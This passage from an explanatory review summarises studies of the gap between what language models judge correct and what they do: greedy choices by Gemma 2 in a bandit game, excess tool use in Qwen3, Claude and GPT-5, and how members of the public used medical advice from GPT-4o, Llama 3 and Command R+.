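Carrying out a strategy in these questions mostly means doing a calculation. A model could understand the principle and intend to use it but make a mistake in the algebra, which would be a different failure from reaching the right result and ignoring it. One question from another part of the test comes closer to the second failure. The models had to work out from sales figures how walking costs rise with distance. GPT-5-mini scored 5.89 out of 10 for its reasoning but 3.56 for its conclusion, and Singh reports that it performed the right test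 and then gave the wrong classification. GPT-4.1-mini's conclusions averaged a much higher 8.78. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the study does not show how much parameter count matters.

### Calculating the best move and not making it

The clearest case of a model ignoring its own result comes from a simpler game. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons, each with a different average reward. A player has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many turns on bad ones. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by giving each button a score, typically

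score = average reward so far + c√(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of turns so far, n is the number of times the player has tried the button, and c sets how much the player values exploration. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. The algorithm tries every button once before it relies on the scores.

The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculation identified the best button in 87% of cases. But when the calculation was right, the model chose that button only 21% of the time. It more often chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (58% of the time by one figure in the paper, 64% by another).

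Schmied and colleagues call this greediness. Larger models were less greedy, up to a point. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the buttons on average, while the 9-billion and 27-billion models both tried about 65%. Writing out their reasoning made more difference than size. When they could not do so, all three models tried only about 25% of the buttons.

Greater size did reduce a different weakness. When the prompt showed one button pressed many times in a row, the smallest model chose that button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were poor. The largest model did so 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

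The models seem to fail specifically because they don't try enough of the options. When the researchers made them press every button once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as UCB. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards also helped, raising the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried by 12 percentage points. A small extra reward for pressing a new button raised it further. The researchers conclude that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But they trained only the two smaller models and compared calculations with choices in the largest one, so the evidence is indirect.

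### What thinking changed in tool use

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared judgement with action in models that can use software tools. Some of its 1,076 benchmark tasks require a tool, such as a weather service for today's forecast, while others, such as translation, require none. The researchers asked each model which tools it would need for a task, without letting it attempt the task. Separately, they let it attempt the task and recorded which tools it used.

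The excess of knowing over acting is the share of tasks that a model judged correctly minus the share on which it acted correctly. On tasks that required tools, the excess was 97.1 − 54.5 = 42.6 points for the version of Qwen3-235B without thinking and 96.5 − 94.5 = 2.0 points for the thinking version. Both versions have 235 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference.

| Model | Tool required: judged correctly | Tool required: acted correctly | No tool required: judged correctly | No tool required: acted correctly |
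|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 97.1% | 54.5% | 8.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.5% | 94.5% | 24.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no thinking | 97.1% | 90.3% | 39.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 97.1% | 92.6% | 40.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 98.1% | 88.1% | 29.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 97.1% | 93.2% | 44.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 96.5% | 51.9% | 41.0% | 30.7% |
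| GPT-5, thinking | 92.6% | 76.8% | 94.2% | 58.6% |

The last two columns make Qwen3's improvement less impressive. The version without thinking correctly classified only 8.0% of the tasks that required no tool. It labelled almost every task as needing one, which guarantees a high score on tasks that do. Its 97.1% is therefore poor evidence that it could distinguish the two kinds of task. The thinking version was somewhat better at identifying tasks that required no tool, but it used unnecessary tools more often. Part of its improvement on the other tasks may come from using tools more readily.

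Thinking was also neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. Qwen3.5-397B had an excess of only 6.8 points without thinking, and thinking reduced it by 2.3 points. This model is larger than Qwen3-235B but also belongs to a newer generation, so either size or training could be responsible. DeepSeek-R1 thinks before it acts and still had an excess of 44.5 points. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 also differ in post-training, so comparing them does not show that the thinking text itself made the model act correctly.

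GPT-5 provides better evidence of a real gap. It usually recognised when it needed a tool and when it did not, but in both cases it acted correctly less often. On tasks that required a tool for only some of their parts, it identified the right tools 81.5% of the time but used exactly those tools only 9.0% of the time. It still completed 63.3% of these tasks successfully, so using the wrong set of tools did not always cause failure.

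Li and colleagues conclude that thinking improves a model's judgement about tools but does not stop it from using tools it does not need. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was better at recognising that a task required no tool but acted on that judgement less often. A model that misses required steps in a simulated consultation may therefore need different training from one that makes unnecessary tool calls, even if both judged their tasks correctly.

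### When people use a model's advice

A person can also get good advice from a model and still not make a good decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema with friends suddenly develops a very severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

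Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might mention. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. They collected 600 responses in each group between August and October 2024.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

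| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right action from the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

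The models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario and about 69% in conversation, a loss of 26 points. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer, so more than half of the loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

Some of the first loss happened because participants left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. A doctor would normally ask for what was missing. The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was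 correctly advised to seek emergency care.

The later loss has a different cause. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than the models' suggestions. Naming the right disease is of little use if the patient cannot tell which suggestion to take seriously. A model might help more, without additional medical knowledge, if it explained which condition was most likely or most dangerous.

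Participants were not ill and may have taken less care than someone with a real headache would. The models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether the people using them would too. Their study does not isolate the effect of model size.

Exam scores did not predict these results well. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Conversations with simulated patients were not much better predictors. When another language model played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Simulated participants and real people also did well on different scenarios. Many newer tests of clinical practice, including the dental interviews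 and Fang and colleagues' consultations, rely on simulated patients, so their scores may overstate how well a model would do with a person who does not know which symptoms matter.
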